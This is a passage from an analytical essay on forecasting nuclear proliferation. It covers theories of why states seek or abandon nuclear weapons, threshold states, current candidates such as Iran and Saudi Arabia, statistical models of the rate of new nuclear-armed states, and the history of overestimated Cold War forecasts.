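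States have inherited nuclear weapons in only one break-up, so it is hard to estimate how often this will happen. But inheritance could add several nuclear-armed states almost at once, without the years of construction that usually give warning. Shaw criticises Narang's approach for treating states as more or less permanent, which risks overlooking the possible collapse of a nuclear-armed one.

### Why states start and stop

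Like Narang, Debs and Monteiro begin with security threats in *Nuclear Politics*. They argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing only if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably deals with. It has the opportunity only if it is strong enough to deter its enemies from attacking first, or if a powerful ally protects it while it builds.

This implies that the states that acquire nuclear weapons will be strong ones under threat, such as the Soviet Union, and weaker ones with a powerful ally they do not entirely trust, such as Pakistan. A weak state with no ally, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein, may badly want the weapons, but its enemies can stop it. A state with a fully reliable ally could probably build them safely but has little reason to.

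The theory also implies that an ally's threat to withdraw protection should stop a weak partner from building a bomb, because the partner might not survive alone long enough to finish one. A strong partner might respond to the same threat by building a bomb, so it needs reassurance instead. South Korea fits the prediction for weak partners, since it stopped its weapons effort in the 1970s after the United States threatened to withdraw its protection. It also follows that, at least among weaker states, an ally that becomes less dependable without leaving may be more likely to cause proliferation than one that leaves altogether.

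Other scholars think that security concerns don't sufficiently explain why states seek nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, list domestic politics and status as further causes. The domestic explanation is that scientists, officers or politicians push for a bomb because the programme serves their own interests, and use foreign threats to justify it. The status explanation is that a government wants the bomb as a sign that its country is a great power. Status can also lead a country to give up a weapons programme, if doing so earns it respect.

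India is hard to explain with a theory based only on security. It lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later, but India did not test a device until 1974 and may not have had a usable weapon until 1986. A government that mainly feared a Chinese attack would probably have moved faster. Prestige and domestic politics can explain why India tested a device without rushing to build weapons, but so can poverty and technical trouble.

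The rival accounts often explain the same event equally well. When South Africa dismantled its bombs, the war in Angola was winding down, which left it with less to fear, but white minority rule was also nearing its end. Sweden gave up its programme after years of disagreement at home, which supports the domestic account. But Levite and Dalton write that Sweden's early nuclear work also won the country a tacit American commitment to protect it, as Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict.

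Security threats probably explain much of why some states start seeking nuclear weapons, while domestic politics seems to matter more for whether a threatened state acquires them. Even this explanation is uncertain. Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had explored nuclear weapons, so we cannot tell from his cases how many equally threatened states never considered them. Switzer adds that Narang has no general theory of how a domestic consensus forms, so a forecaster using Narang's questions would still have to guess the answer to one of the most important.

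### How attempts end

Military attacks have a mixed record of ending nuclear programmes. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor it lost in 2007. Iraq lost its Osirak reactor to an Israeli air strike in 1981 but went on to run a large secret programme, which inspectors mostly missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack can destroy a plant while making the government want a bomb more. Levite and Dalton suggest that Iran's leaders might compare their own experience, and that of Iraq, Libya and Ukraine, with that of North Korea, which built weapons and has not suffered a similar attack.

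Diplomatic and economic pressure works best on states that depend on whoever applies it. The United States could stop South Korea because South Korea relied on American protection. It had much less influence over North Korea, with which it negotiated the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea stopped producing plutonium at its Yongbyon reactor under the agreement, and Shaw describes the halt as a real, verified obstacle while it lasted. But North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment, the United States was slow to keep its own promises, and the agreement collapsed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also limited a programme without ending it, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Narang regards such agreements as valuable partly because they cause delays during which domestic politics may change.

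Security guarantees seem to have ended more attempts than bombing has. The United States gave defence commitments to many of the countries that had explored building a bomb, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. West Germany and Italy also came to host American bombs under NATO's nuclear sharing. Some of these attempts may have been partly bargaining. Levite and Dalton think that Italy drew American attention to its joint weapons work with France and West Germany, and was eventually rewarded with a place in nuclear sharing. A list of past attempts may therefore exaggerate how many governments firmly intended to build a bomb.

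It may also exaggerate how many gave up for good. Levite's earlier study of states that turned back explains much of their behaviour as hedging. A country that stopped because of a security guarantee keeps its engineers and much of its technology, and can reconsider if the guarantee weakens. Just Security's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) attributes the small number of new nuclear-armed states since 1970 partly to agreement among the five nuclear-weapon states and to limits on the spread of technology. It warns that the political order behind those efforts is collapsing.

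### The threshold state

Some states stop just short of building a bomb and stay there. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that could have its first nuclear explosive device about three to six months after deciding to build it. Their definition also requires the state to intend to reach this point and go no further for the moment, to have a plan for finishing quickly, and to have some idea of how to benefit politically in the meantime.

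This makes the term narrower than in ordinary use. Levite and Dalton use "nuclear latency" for the position of a country whose civil nuclear industry gives it relevant skills but which has no plan for a weapon. A country that deliberately keeps the option open but would need more than six months is hedging. A state that has produced the cores and components of a bomb has arguably passed the threshold, even if it keeps the parts in separate buildings. Pakistan reportedly did this in the early 1990s.

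A state can stay at the nuclear threshold for years, though much of the literature treats the threshold as a stage on the way to a bomb. India probably stayed there from 1974 until it began to make weapons in the late 1980s or early 1990s. Japan has had many of the necessary capabilities since the 1970s, but it may not meet the test of intent.

The law is one reason states can stay in this position. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from manufacturing or acquiring them, but it does not define "manufacture" or ban the production of weapons-usable material under inspection. Levite and Dalton say the negotiators understood this. Some governments would sign only if they kept the means to change course in an emergency, and the treaty lets a member withdraw with ninety days' notice.

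Staying at the threshold can also be politically convenient. A leader can tell supporters of a bomb that the option remains and tell opponents that the country has no weapons. Foreign governments may offer aid or protection in return for a promise to go no further. Enemies may hold back for fear of provoking the state into building a bomb. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* names Yugoslavia, Argentina, Spain and Taiwan among the countries that have used their ability to make a bomb to deter threats or gain influence.

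Remaining at the threshold of building a weapon also has disadvantages. Fissile material keeps for a long time, but plants need maintenance and experienced staff retire. Other governments may misjudge what the state intends and attack it. Iran had gone further than any other state without nuclear weapons in enriching uranium, and this did not protect it from attack in 2025 or 2026. Other governments could conclude that the threshold is too dangerous to approach, or that a state that reaches it should go on to build a weapon.

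### The candidates in December 2026

**Iran** has the most advanced capability of any state widely suspected of wanting a bomb, but nobody outside the country can say how much is left. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms in its September report. That estimate dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and the IAEA cannot establish the stock's current size, composition or location. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, 440.9 kilograms at that level would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

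Iran's ability to do so is in doubt. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites. But the IAEA has not inspected another plant, at Isfahan, which it had planned to visit on 13 June 2025. Reuters reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In the three months before the IAEA's November meeting, inspectors in Iran visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

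Whether Iran is still a threshold state therefore depends on facts that are not public. It might need only months to make a device if it can recover the uranium and has a working enrichment plant, but years if the uranium is under rubble and the centrifuges are gone. Iranian officials say they will keep their nuclear gains but go no further, and they have long cited a religious ruling against nuclear weapons by the country's supreme leader. The best-documented weapons work is old. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear device before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued after that.

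**Saudi Arabia** is almost the reverse case, with unusually open intent and little capability. Its leaders have said they will match Iran if Iran gets a nuclear weapon, but the kingdom has no known enrichment plant, and there is no public evidence of work on a weapon. *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026) reported in July that the country's civil nuclear agreement with the United States could open the way to uranium enrichment in the kingdom. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, the agreement will probably come into force later this month, although the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out. Enrichment under inspection would not make Saudi Arabia nuclear-armed, but it would give the country experience with the hardest step. Switzer notes that Narang sees Saudi Arabia as a state that might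 one day manage a sheltered pursuit.

**South Korea** has a large civil nuclear industry, advanced missiles and an abandoned weapons programme from the 1970s. Many of its politicians and some former officials now call for "nuclear latency", explicitly meaning the ability to develop nuclear weapons. In Levite and Dalton's terms, this would be hedging because it is deliberate. There is no public evidence that South Korea has resumed work on a weapon, and politicians' calls for latency are weaker evidence of intent than a government decision.

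**Japan** is closer to a bomb in technical terms. Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but they find little public evidence of active plans to do so. By the IAEA's measure, the separated plutonium in the country, all of it under inspection, would be enough for more than a thousand weapons. The political debate has changed. In 2025 the prime minister announced that the government would reassess Japan's three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. The announcement met opposition at home. Dropping only the third principle could let American weapons into Japan but would not make Japan a nuclear-armed state.

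European governments unsure of American protection have shown more interest in allies' nuclear weapons than in building their own. In March 2025, President Emmanuel Macron offered to open a debate on using France's nuclear deterrent to protect other European countries. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", which could mean hosting allied weapons or something more ambitious. In June 2026, Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from the country's nuclear energy law. Neither Poland nor Finland is known to be working on a weapon. Poland has no operating nuclear power plant, and Finland has several reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

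French protection would be a form of extended deterrence, in which a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally with its nuclear weapons. If Poland or Finland accepted it, the number of nuclear-armed states would stay at nine, but France could be drawn into a nuclear crisis over an ally's territory. If the promise seemed weak, some of those allies might eventually want nuclear weapons of their own.

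## How fast new nuclear-armed states have appeared

By the usual test dates, eight states have followed the United States in acquiring nuclear weapons. The first four did so within about 19 years of the American test of July 1945, and the next four took another 42 years. No state has joined them since North Korea's first test on 9 October 2006. By December 2026 that gap had lasted 20.2 years, longer than any earlier gap between new nuclear-armed states.

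This looks like a slowdown, but with only eight events, a steady rate could have produced the same pattern by chance. If the rate has been steady, a new nuclear-armed state in the next ten years is more than twice as likely as it would be if the slowdown is real and continues.

### A constant rate

In the simplest model, a new nuclear-armed state is equally likely to appear in any year, whatever happened in earlier years. Spencer Graves of EffectiveDefense.org starts from this model in *Forecasting nuclear proliferation*, which he wrote on Wikiversity in 2020. He dates each state's entry by its first nuclear test, counts the 1979 Vela flash as Israel's test, and leaves out South Africa.

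To estimate the average gap between entries, he has to deal with the last gap, which has not ended. Leaving it out would make entries look more frequent than they are. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, shows the standard solution, using nuclear crises as his example. Each finished gap contributes the probability density of a gap of exactly that length, and the unfinished one contributes the chance of a gap at least as long as the wait so far. A constant hazard rate produces gaps with an exponential distribution. If their mean is τ, the likelihood of eight finished gaps and one unfinished gap is

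L = (1/τ⁸) × exp(−T/τ)

where T is the whole time since the first American test. L is largest when τ = T/8, so the best estimate is simply the total time divided by the number of entries.

In 2020, T was 74.8 years, and Graves got a mean of 9.3 years. By December 2026, T had reached 81.4 years, which gives a mean of 10.2 years. Each year without a new nuclear-armed state adds only an eighth of a year to the estimate.

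At that rate, the chance that a given gap lasts 20.2 years or more is exp(−20.2/10.2), or about 14%. This figure makes the current wait look more surprising than it is, because it applies to a gap singled out for being long. If eight entries fell at random over 81.4 years at a steady rate, the chance that at least one of the nine gaps, counting those at either end, lasted 20.2 years or more would be 77%. The timing of the long gaps, which come late in the record, is better evidence of a slowdown.

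The result also depends on when the count starts. Graves, in *Time to next new nuclear-weapon state*, starts from 1979 and finds two new states in 40 years, which gives a mean gap of 20 years and an 80% chance that the next entry comes between 2 and 46 years later. He adds that uncertainty about the mean would raise the chance of falling outside that range from 20% to perhaps 50%. Extending his count to December 2026 gives a mean of 23.6 years, more than twice the figure for the whole period. But Graves chose 1979 because a chart of the gaps seemed to show a slowdown, so this calculation assumes the rate has fallen and can't be used to test whether it has.

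### Testing for a slowdown

To test for a slowdown, Graves uses Poisson regression, a method for modelling counts of events. He records how many states first tested in each year, which is one in eight of the years and zero in all the others. The model then lets the expected number in year t, written λₜ, change over time:

log λₜ = a + bt

The logarithm keeps the expected number above zero. The rate is constant if b is zero and falls by the same percentage every year if b is negative. Fitted to the dates up to December 2026, the model gives a rate of about one entry every four years in 1945, falling by about 2.5% a year to one every 33 years now.

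In 2020 Graves tested whether b differs from zero and got a p-value of 0.21. If the rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong, in either direction, would have appeared in about 21% of records. Researchers usually call a trend statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%.

Graves keeps the trend in his forecast because a non-significant trend may still be real. He uses Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it fits and combines the models' forecasts. Starting from equal weights, he ends with 79% on a constant rate and 21% on a trend.

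The 79% depends heavily on a penalty for complexity. The trend fits the 2020 record a little more than twice as well as the constant rate does, but it has an extra parameter, and adding parameters nearly always improves a model's fit. The method therefore divides the trend's odds by the square root of the number of yearly observations, which is about 8.6 for 74 years. The same calculation for December 2026 gives the trend a weight of about 28%, so more than six further years without a new nuclear-armed state have changed the balance only slightly.

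The weights also depend on which models are compared. Graves tried a second mixture that added models in which the rate falls with the second, third or fourth power of time. The weight on the constant rate dropped from 79% to 49% on the same data, because four versions of a slowdown now shared the prior weight instead of one. He finds the added curves less plausible than the straight line. Graves and Samuelson (2020) tried to add a fifth power in *Forecasting nuclear proliferation/Simulating nuclear proliferation*, but the software could not estimate it. They attribute this to having only eight years with an entry.

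I would not treat either 79% or 49% as the probability that the rate has been constant. Someone who expected the Non-Proliferation Treaty to slow the spread of weapons could reasonably start with a higher probability of a slowdown, and with so little data, their final probability would be higher too.

### Graves's forecasts and what happened

Graves ran 5,000 simulations of the years 2020 to 2093. The median number of nuclear-armed states in 2093 was 16.3 with the first mixture and 14.5 with the second. The medians are not whole numbers because they summarise expected numbers. For the second mixture, Graves and Samuelson give an 80% prediction range of 0 to 15 new states, or 9 to 24 in total.

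These medians depend largely on the assumption of a constant rate. If the rate instead kept falling along the best-fitting trend, the expected number in 2093 would be about 10. The median of 16.3 is therefore roughly what results if the average pace since 1945 continues, and the simulations add little evidence that it will.

The first mixture gave a 40% chance of at least one new nuclear-armed state by 2025, and the second gave 29% by 2024. No tenth state had appeared by either date, and none was known by 1 December 2026. This is only weak evidence against Graves's forecasts, since both gave a better than even chance of no new state. Even a constant rate of one new state every 9.3 years would give a 49% chance of none between April 2020 and December 2026. His long-range medians are just as hard to fault so far, because they imply roughly one new state a decade, which would put the expected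 number today less than one above the actual nine.

Wikiversity concludes that proliferation will probably continue until a nuclear war destroys the means of making weapons, or until international law protects weak states much better than it does now. In the simulations, 94% of futures under the first mixture and 73% under the second had at least one more nuclear-armed state by 2093. These figures make it unwise to assume that the number will stay at nine. But the models include neither nuclear war nor changes in international law, so they don't show that only one of these could stop the number from growing.

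### The square-root curve

Peterson, in *Is there a "theory" for nuclear proliferation?*, a 2013 conference abstract, makes the rate depend on how many states already have nuclear weapons. He assumes that embargoes and other pressure slow the growth, and that the rate of growth is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of nuclear-armed states:

dn/dt = k/n

Multiplying both sides by n and integrating gives n²/2 = kt, if n is taken as zero at the start in 1945. So

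n = √(2kt)

and the number grows with the square root of time. Going from five states to ten takes three times as long as reaching five did. Starting the curve at one state in 1945, which is more realistic, makes almost no difference to the later figures.

The curve has one unknown, k, so a single point determines it. If the curve passes through nine states in October 2006, when t was 61.2 years, it gives a tenth state in early 2021 and 10.4 states in December 2026. A fit to all of Graves's test dates gives a tenth state around the end of 2023. Both fits now give more nuclear-armed states than there are.

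Peterson reports excellent agreement between his model and the nine nuclear-armed states known in 2013. His curve does fit closely. It passes through nine in 2006 and five in mid-1964, a few months before China's test made it the fifth such state. But a running total can only go up, so a smooth rising curve will often fit it well even if the reasoning behind the curve is wrong. Peterson takes the fit as a sign that non-proliferation efforts have worked, but grants that the real causes must be more complex than his model.

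The rate could also have fallen, with or without embargoes, because the richest and most determined states got weapons first and fewer such states remained. According to Wikiversity, the nuclear-armed states with larger economies tended to get their weapons earlier. A shortage of material seems a less likely cause. Wikiversity cites an estimate by the atmospheric scientist Owen Toon and colleagues that in 2003 another 32 countries had enough fissile material for a weapon.

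Peterson's equation describes a smooth average, but it can also be read as giving the chance that a new nuclear-armed state appears in a given year. With nine states, that chance is k/9, or about 7%, until a tenth appears. The chance of no new state in the 20.2 years since North Korea's test would then be 23%, so the absence of a tenth is not strong evidence against this version either.

### Why eight entries cannot settle it

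The table compares the models using the same first-test dates. In the square-root row, Peterson's equation is interpreted as the yearly chance that a new nuclear-armed state appears, starting from today's nine.

| Model | Average wait at today's rate | Chance of no entry since October 2006 | Chance of an entry in the next ten years | Expected number of states at the end of 2093 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
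| Constant rate since 1945 | 10.2 years | 14% | 63% | 15.6 |
| Square-root model | 13.6 years | 23% | 52% | 13.0 |
| Constant rate since 1979 | 23.6 years | 43% | 35% | 11.8 |
| Rate falling steadily with time | 33 years | 45% | 23% | 10.0 |

None of these models is clearly inconsistent with the record, yet their estimates of the chance that a new nuclear-armed state will appear in the next decade range from 23% to 63%. The third column also somewhat overstates how well the models in the last two rows fit, because their rates are based partly on the same long wait they are supposed to explain.

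A simpler test shows how little we can infer from the dates. Six of the eight entries came before March 1986, the midpoint of the 81.4 years, and two after. If the rate had been constant, each entry would have been equally likely to fall in either half, and a split at least as uneven as six to two, in either direction, would occur 29% of the time.

If the rate really had halved in March 1986, each of the eight entries would have had a two-in-three chance of falling in the first half of the period. Only a split of eight to nothing would be significant at the usual 5% level, and the chance of that split would be about 4%, so the test would almost always miss a halving. Even if the rate had fallen by nine-tenths, the test would miss the change slightly more than half the time.

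A test that uses the exact dates is more sensitive, but it still doesn't clearly show that the rate changed. If the rate were constant, the average date of entry should be near the midpoint of the period, but it is in the spring of 1973. A constant rate would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 12% of the time. The same test on the record up to 2020 gives 21%, as does Graves's regression.

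If a tenth state tested a nuclear weapon this month, the 12% would rise to 37%, and most of the evidence for a slowdown would be gone. If no new state tested one, the figure would not fall below 5% until early 2038.

Disputed entry dates change the 12% figure by only a few percentage points. Moving Israel's entry from 1979 to 1967 lowers it to about 8%. Using the dates when states probably first had usable weapons, and including South Africa, gives about 10%.

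The small number of entries is a harder problem to correct for. Even if the rate has been constant, eight entries in 81.4 years are consistent with a true average gap of about 5 to 24 years (95% confidence interval). That range assumes the entries were independent, which they probably weren't, since India's weapons gave Pakistan a reason to build its own, and Saudi Arabia's leaders have said they would match Iran. Linked entries provide less information about the rate than independent ones, so the true uncertainty is wider.

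### Models of individual countries

All of these models use only dates, so they would give the same forecast whether Iran had 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or none. Political scientists have tried to do better by estimating each country's chance of seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons.

Their data usually have one row for each country in each year, with the country's wealth, rivals, alliances and so on. A common form of hazard model then multiplies a baseline rate by the effect of each of these variables:

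hazard = baseline × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a variable and each β is a coefficient the researcher estimates. For example, x₁ might be 1 for a country with a great-power security guarantee and 0 for one without. If β₁ were −0.69, the guarantee would halve the country's chance of proliferating in any given year, all else being equal, because exp(−0.69) is about 0.5.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that separates three stages: exploring nuclear weapons, pursuing them and acquiring them. Using hazard models and multinomial logit, which estimates the chances of several possible outcomes together, they found that proliferation is strongly associated with a country's level of economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power security guarantee and little integration into the world economy. The results for threats and guarantees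 fit the theories of Narang and of Debs and Monteiro, which rest largely on case histories. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) found that earlier regression studies supported the basic structure of its own model, which measures a country's nuclear capability by its technical knowledge, material resources and economic ability.

Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, divide proliferation into two stages, having a weapons programme and having weapons. They treat a programme as a practical precondition for possession. Separating the stages is sensible because a variable may matter at one and not the other. For example, a country might start a programme in response to a threat but lack the industry to finish it. Separating them also gives researchers more cases to study, since about twice as many states have tried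 to build a bomb as have succeeded.

In *Forecasting nuclear weapons proliferation*, Tago and Singer (2014) apply a hazard model to forecasting. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) object in *Predicting Proliferation* that earlier quantitative studies mostly set out to explain past cases, and they use statistical learning methods to build a model for predicting new cases.

Country-level data can hide the small-sample problem, but they do not remove it. A data set of 150 countries over 50 years has 7,500 rows but no more than ten acquisitions. Most rows record a year in which a country such as Denmark or Uruguay did not build a bomb. Solingen and Malnight (2023) add in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* that the observations aren't truly independent across time or space.

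*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) makes five criticisms of this literature. The start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, but researchers rarely check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. Their variables omit prestige and bureaucratic power, and measure factors such as the non-proliferation regime poorly. Researchers often choose methods and data for convenience. Some of their findings repeat what people already knew or believed, and others leave out facts that matter to policymakers.

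The choice of entry date seems to matter especially for hazard models. Graves's overall rate hardly changes if India is counted as nuclear-armed from 1986 rather than 1974. But a model of India's decision has to match the entry date with the threats, alliances and economy of that time, all of which can change in twelve years.

In 2016, the political scientist Mark Bell systematically tested explanations of nuclear proliferation from earlier studies. According to Solingen and Malnight, he examined 31 variables, about three for every state that has ever acquired nuclear weapons. He checked whether each variable's effect held when the rest of the model changed, and whether models built on some cases could predict others. No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the published models predicted little better than an extremely simple one.

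This result weakens the case for using these models to forecast. It does not show that threats or guarantees are irrelevant, and Bell warns against that conclusion. A variable can fail the test because it poorly measures something that matters. Solingen and Malnight give the example of trade openness, which researchers use as a sign that a government wants to join the world economy. This measure would have missed South Korean president Park Chung-hee's turn towards the world economy in 1964, when the country still traded very little.

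Bell also criticises the usual assumption that a variable has the same effect in every period. If a security threat was more likely to lead a state to build a bomb in 1955 than in 2005, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty came in between, a model that pools the periods before and after the treaty will give a figure that is wrong for both. Estimating the effect separately for each period would split an already tiny number of acquisitions in two.

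For now, country-level models are probably more useful for deciding what to watch than for estimating a probability. An analyst can reasonably worry more about a threatened country that loses its security guarantee, but to make a forecast for 2050, the analyst would also have to predict which guarantees will still exist.

### States that leave

Another limitation of Graves's and Peterson's models is that they include states acquiring nuclear weapons but not states giving them up, which only South Africa has done. Graves's models also leave out South Africa's acquisition, because it had no acknowledged test and so isn't in his data.

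Because of this omission, a model of entries shows growth from eight to nine in 2006, although the number of states possessing nuclear weapons had probably already reached nine around 1990. Peterson's equation makes growth faster when n is smaller, so taken literally, it oddly implies that South Africa's disarmament made the next entry more likely.

Ten states have had nuclear weapons, for a combined total of about 527 years, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. That is a departure rate of about 0.2% per state per year. Nine states, including South Africa, have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945. If new states keep acquiring them at the same rate and none gives them up, there would be about 16.4 nuclear-armed states at the end of 2093. As a rough correction, allowing for departures at the past rate lowers this to about 14.9.

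That correction rests on a single case, South Africa, which is much less evidence than even eight entries. If the number of nuclear-armed states stayed near nine, the 95% range for the departure rate would allow anywhere from almost no departures to about six by 2093. South Africa also disarmed in circumstances that no current nuclear-armed state shares.

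## What forecasters expected and what they expect now

Forecasters who rely on judgement can use what they know about particular countries. Even so, for most of the nuclear age, intelligence analysts, politicians and scholars repeatedly expected far more nuclear-armed states than there turned out to be.

### Forecasts from 1957 to 1963

US intelligence analysts began to follow possible new nuclear-armed states closely in 1957. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) traces their forecasts through declassified documents. In June 1957 the analysts judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce nuclear weapons within ten years without outside help, although Canada seemed the least inclined to. They thought West Germany might be able to by the end of that period, and they expected Japan to start a weapons programme without hurrying. They put China near the bottom of the list. France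 tested in 1960 and China in 1964, and none of the other four has built a nuclear weapon.

In September 1960 the analysts estimated that Sweden would need seven to eight years to develop a nuclear weapon and West Germany six to eight. They named seven more countries, including Italy, Norway and Australia, that would be able to build one but seemed uninterested. This time they correctly expected China's first test between 1962 and 1964, but in 1962 they changed their minds and thought it might come several years after 1963.

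In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President John F. Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years. He listed China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, and thought falling costs might allow many others to follow.

Kennedy gave the best-known warning of the period on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. He was "haunted by the feeling" that, if the talks failed, the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and reach 15 or 20 five years later (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He then spoke of a possible world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons.

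Later writers often quote these numbers without the condition. Yusuf, for example, writes that Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states by the 1970s, but Kennedy was giving the total number there might be if the talks failed.

The table compares the numerical forecasts with the number of states that, on today's evidence, had usable weapons at the time. It also includes two later forecasts, one by the British writer Leonard Beaton and one by Yusuf himself.

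| Forecaster and date | Forecast number of nuclear-armed states | Target date | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara, February 1963 | At least 12 | Early 1973 | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 10, unless talks succeeded | 1970 | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 or 20, unless talks succeeded | 1975 | 6 |
| Beaton, 1966 | 32 | 1995 | 8 |
| Yusuf, January 2009 | About the same as in 2009 (9) | 2020 | 9 |

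McNamara chose his countries better than his total suggests. Four of his eight (China, Israel, India and South Africa) eventually built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel did so within ten years. He missed Pakistan and North Korea.

Forecasts of when a particular country would test were sometimes too late and sometimes too early. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. In 1963 they expected India to test in 1967 or 1968, but it tested in 1974.

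### From industrial to developing countries

Until 1964, forecasters mainly asked which countries could build a bomb, so most of the candidates they named were rich industrial countries. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technology to identify twelve countries that could produce a few plutonium weapons within five years. Ten of them were industrial, including Belgium, Canada, Italy and Switzerland. The British politician Denis Healey wrote that year that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet "resisted the temptation" to do so.

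China's test in October 1964 showed that a poor country could build a nuclear bomb if its government was determined enough. By January 1966, US intelligence analysts no longer listed any industrial country among the most likely to build one next. They thought only India could do so within the next several years, and that Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt were further behind and would need foreign help. This was one of the better forecasts of the Cold War. India was the next state to test, and Pakistan and South Africa later built weapons.

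India's test in 1974 made forecasters more pessimistic. A year later the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) named ten countries with the potential and a motive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Two of the ten have since built nuclear weapons. Other analysts expected chain reactions, in which one country's bomb would lead its rivals to build their own. Lewis Dunn and William Overholt sketched five such chains in 1977, one running from Japan through the Philippines, Indonesia and Australia to West Germany, Italy and Spain.

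After the Cold War, the list of states that forecasters expected to seek nuclear weapons became shorter and almost entirely Asian. Yusuf notes that forecasters seldom expected chain reactions of proliferation among industrial countries but treated them as nearly inevitable among developing ones. Pakistan armed itself largely because of India, which gives this idea some support, but Japan and South Korea did not follow North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test.

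According to Yusuf, every state that acquired nuclear weapons had appeared on some list of suspects beforehand. But if every country forecasters had ever considered a leading suspect had armed, there would have been at least 19 nuclear-armed states by 2009 instead of nine. Lists this broad can help an intelligence agency decide where to look, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many states will arm, especially if the forecaster counts every name as certain.

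### Were the forecasts wrong, or did the warnings work?

People can prevent a forecast from coming true if it alarms them enough to act. Kennedy clearly hoped for this. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to a partial test ban later in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature five years later. Yusuf thinks Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, may well have emphasized arms control because intelligence analysts repeatedly advised that such agreements could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The analysts had also written in 1960 that European countries would hold back from developing nuclear weapons as long as American security guarantees remained credible, and the United States maintained those guarantees.

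The partial test ban probably did little by itself to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It left underground tests legal, and Israel and South Africa built weapons without any acknowledged test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and security guarantees are more plausible causes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the United States and other countries have been "relatively successful" at preventing proliferation (CNAS 2026). Just Security calls the efforts since 1970 "remarkably successful".

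But policy cannot explain all of the overestimate, because many of the countries on the lists were not trying to build a bomb. In his memorandum, McNamara rated how much each country wanted nuclear weapons. Of the eight on his list, he rated only China and Israel above "moderate", and those were the two that armed within ten years. The ratings were not perfect, since he thought Egypt as motivated as Israel, but they were much more accurate than his total. Kennedy did not mention such differences between countries in public.

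A rough calculation also suggests that American policy explains only part of the gap between Kennedy's figure and the actual number. Even if American policy was the only thing that stopped West Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan from arming by 1975, there would have been 12 nuclear-armed states without it, still fewer than Kennedy's 15 or 20.

Forecasts also stayed too high after the policies were in place. The CIA drew up its list of ten in 1975, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for five years. One could argue that this list also prompted action that made it wrong, since South Korea, which was on it, did stop under American pressure. That argument is hard to refute because nobody can observe the same decades without the policies, but it would also excuse any failed warning, however careless. Most likely, policy stopped a handful of countries, and forecasters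 were wrong about many of the others because they assumed that countries able to build nuclear weapons intended to do so.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the errors come from how American experts understand nuclear history: they assume the spread of nuclear weapons can be slowed but not reversed. He blames this view partly on the word "proliferation", a biological term for cells multiplying that also has associations with cancer. The word suggests that the weapons multiply by themselves wherever the technology exists, and that one new arsenal produces others.

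The historical record contradicts both ideas. Pelopidas counts 28 states that gave up their nuclear ambitions and ten that achieved them. Egypt began a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, when few people knew about Israel's. It gave up in the early 1970s, after Israel had defeated it in war and Israel's programme had become better known. If one country's bomb reliably led its rivals to build their own, Egypt should have kept trying as it learned more about Israel's programme.

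Pelopidas also thinks experts remember selectively, recalling the states that surprised them by getting the bomb and forgetting the more numerous ones that surprised them by giving up. When American forces found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, some experts first suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion. Pelopidas adds that experts expect a public warning to act as a "self-denying prophecy", one that helps prevent what it predicts. This makes it hard for them to learn from mistakes, because they can count a warning as a success whether or not it comes true.

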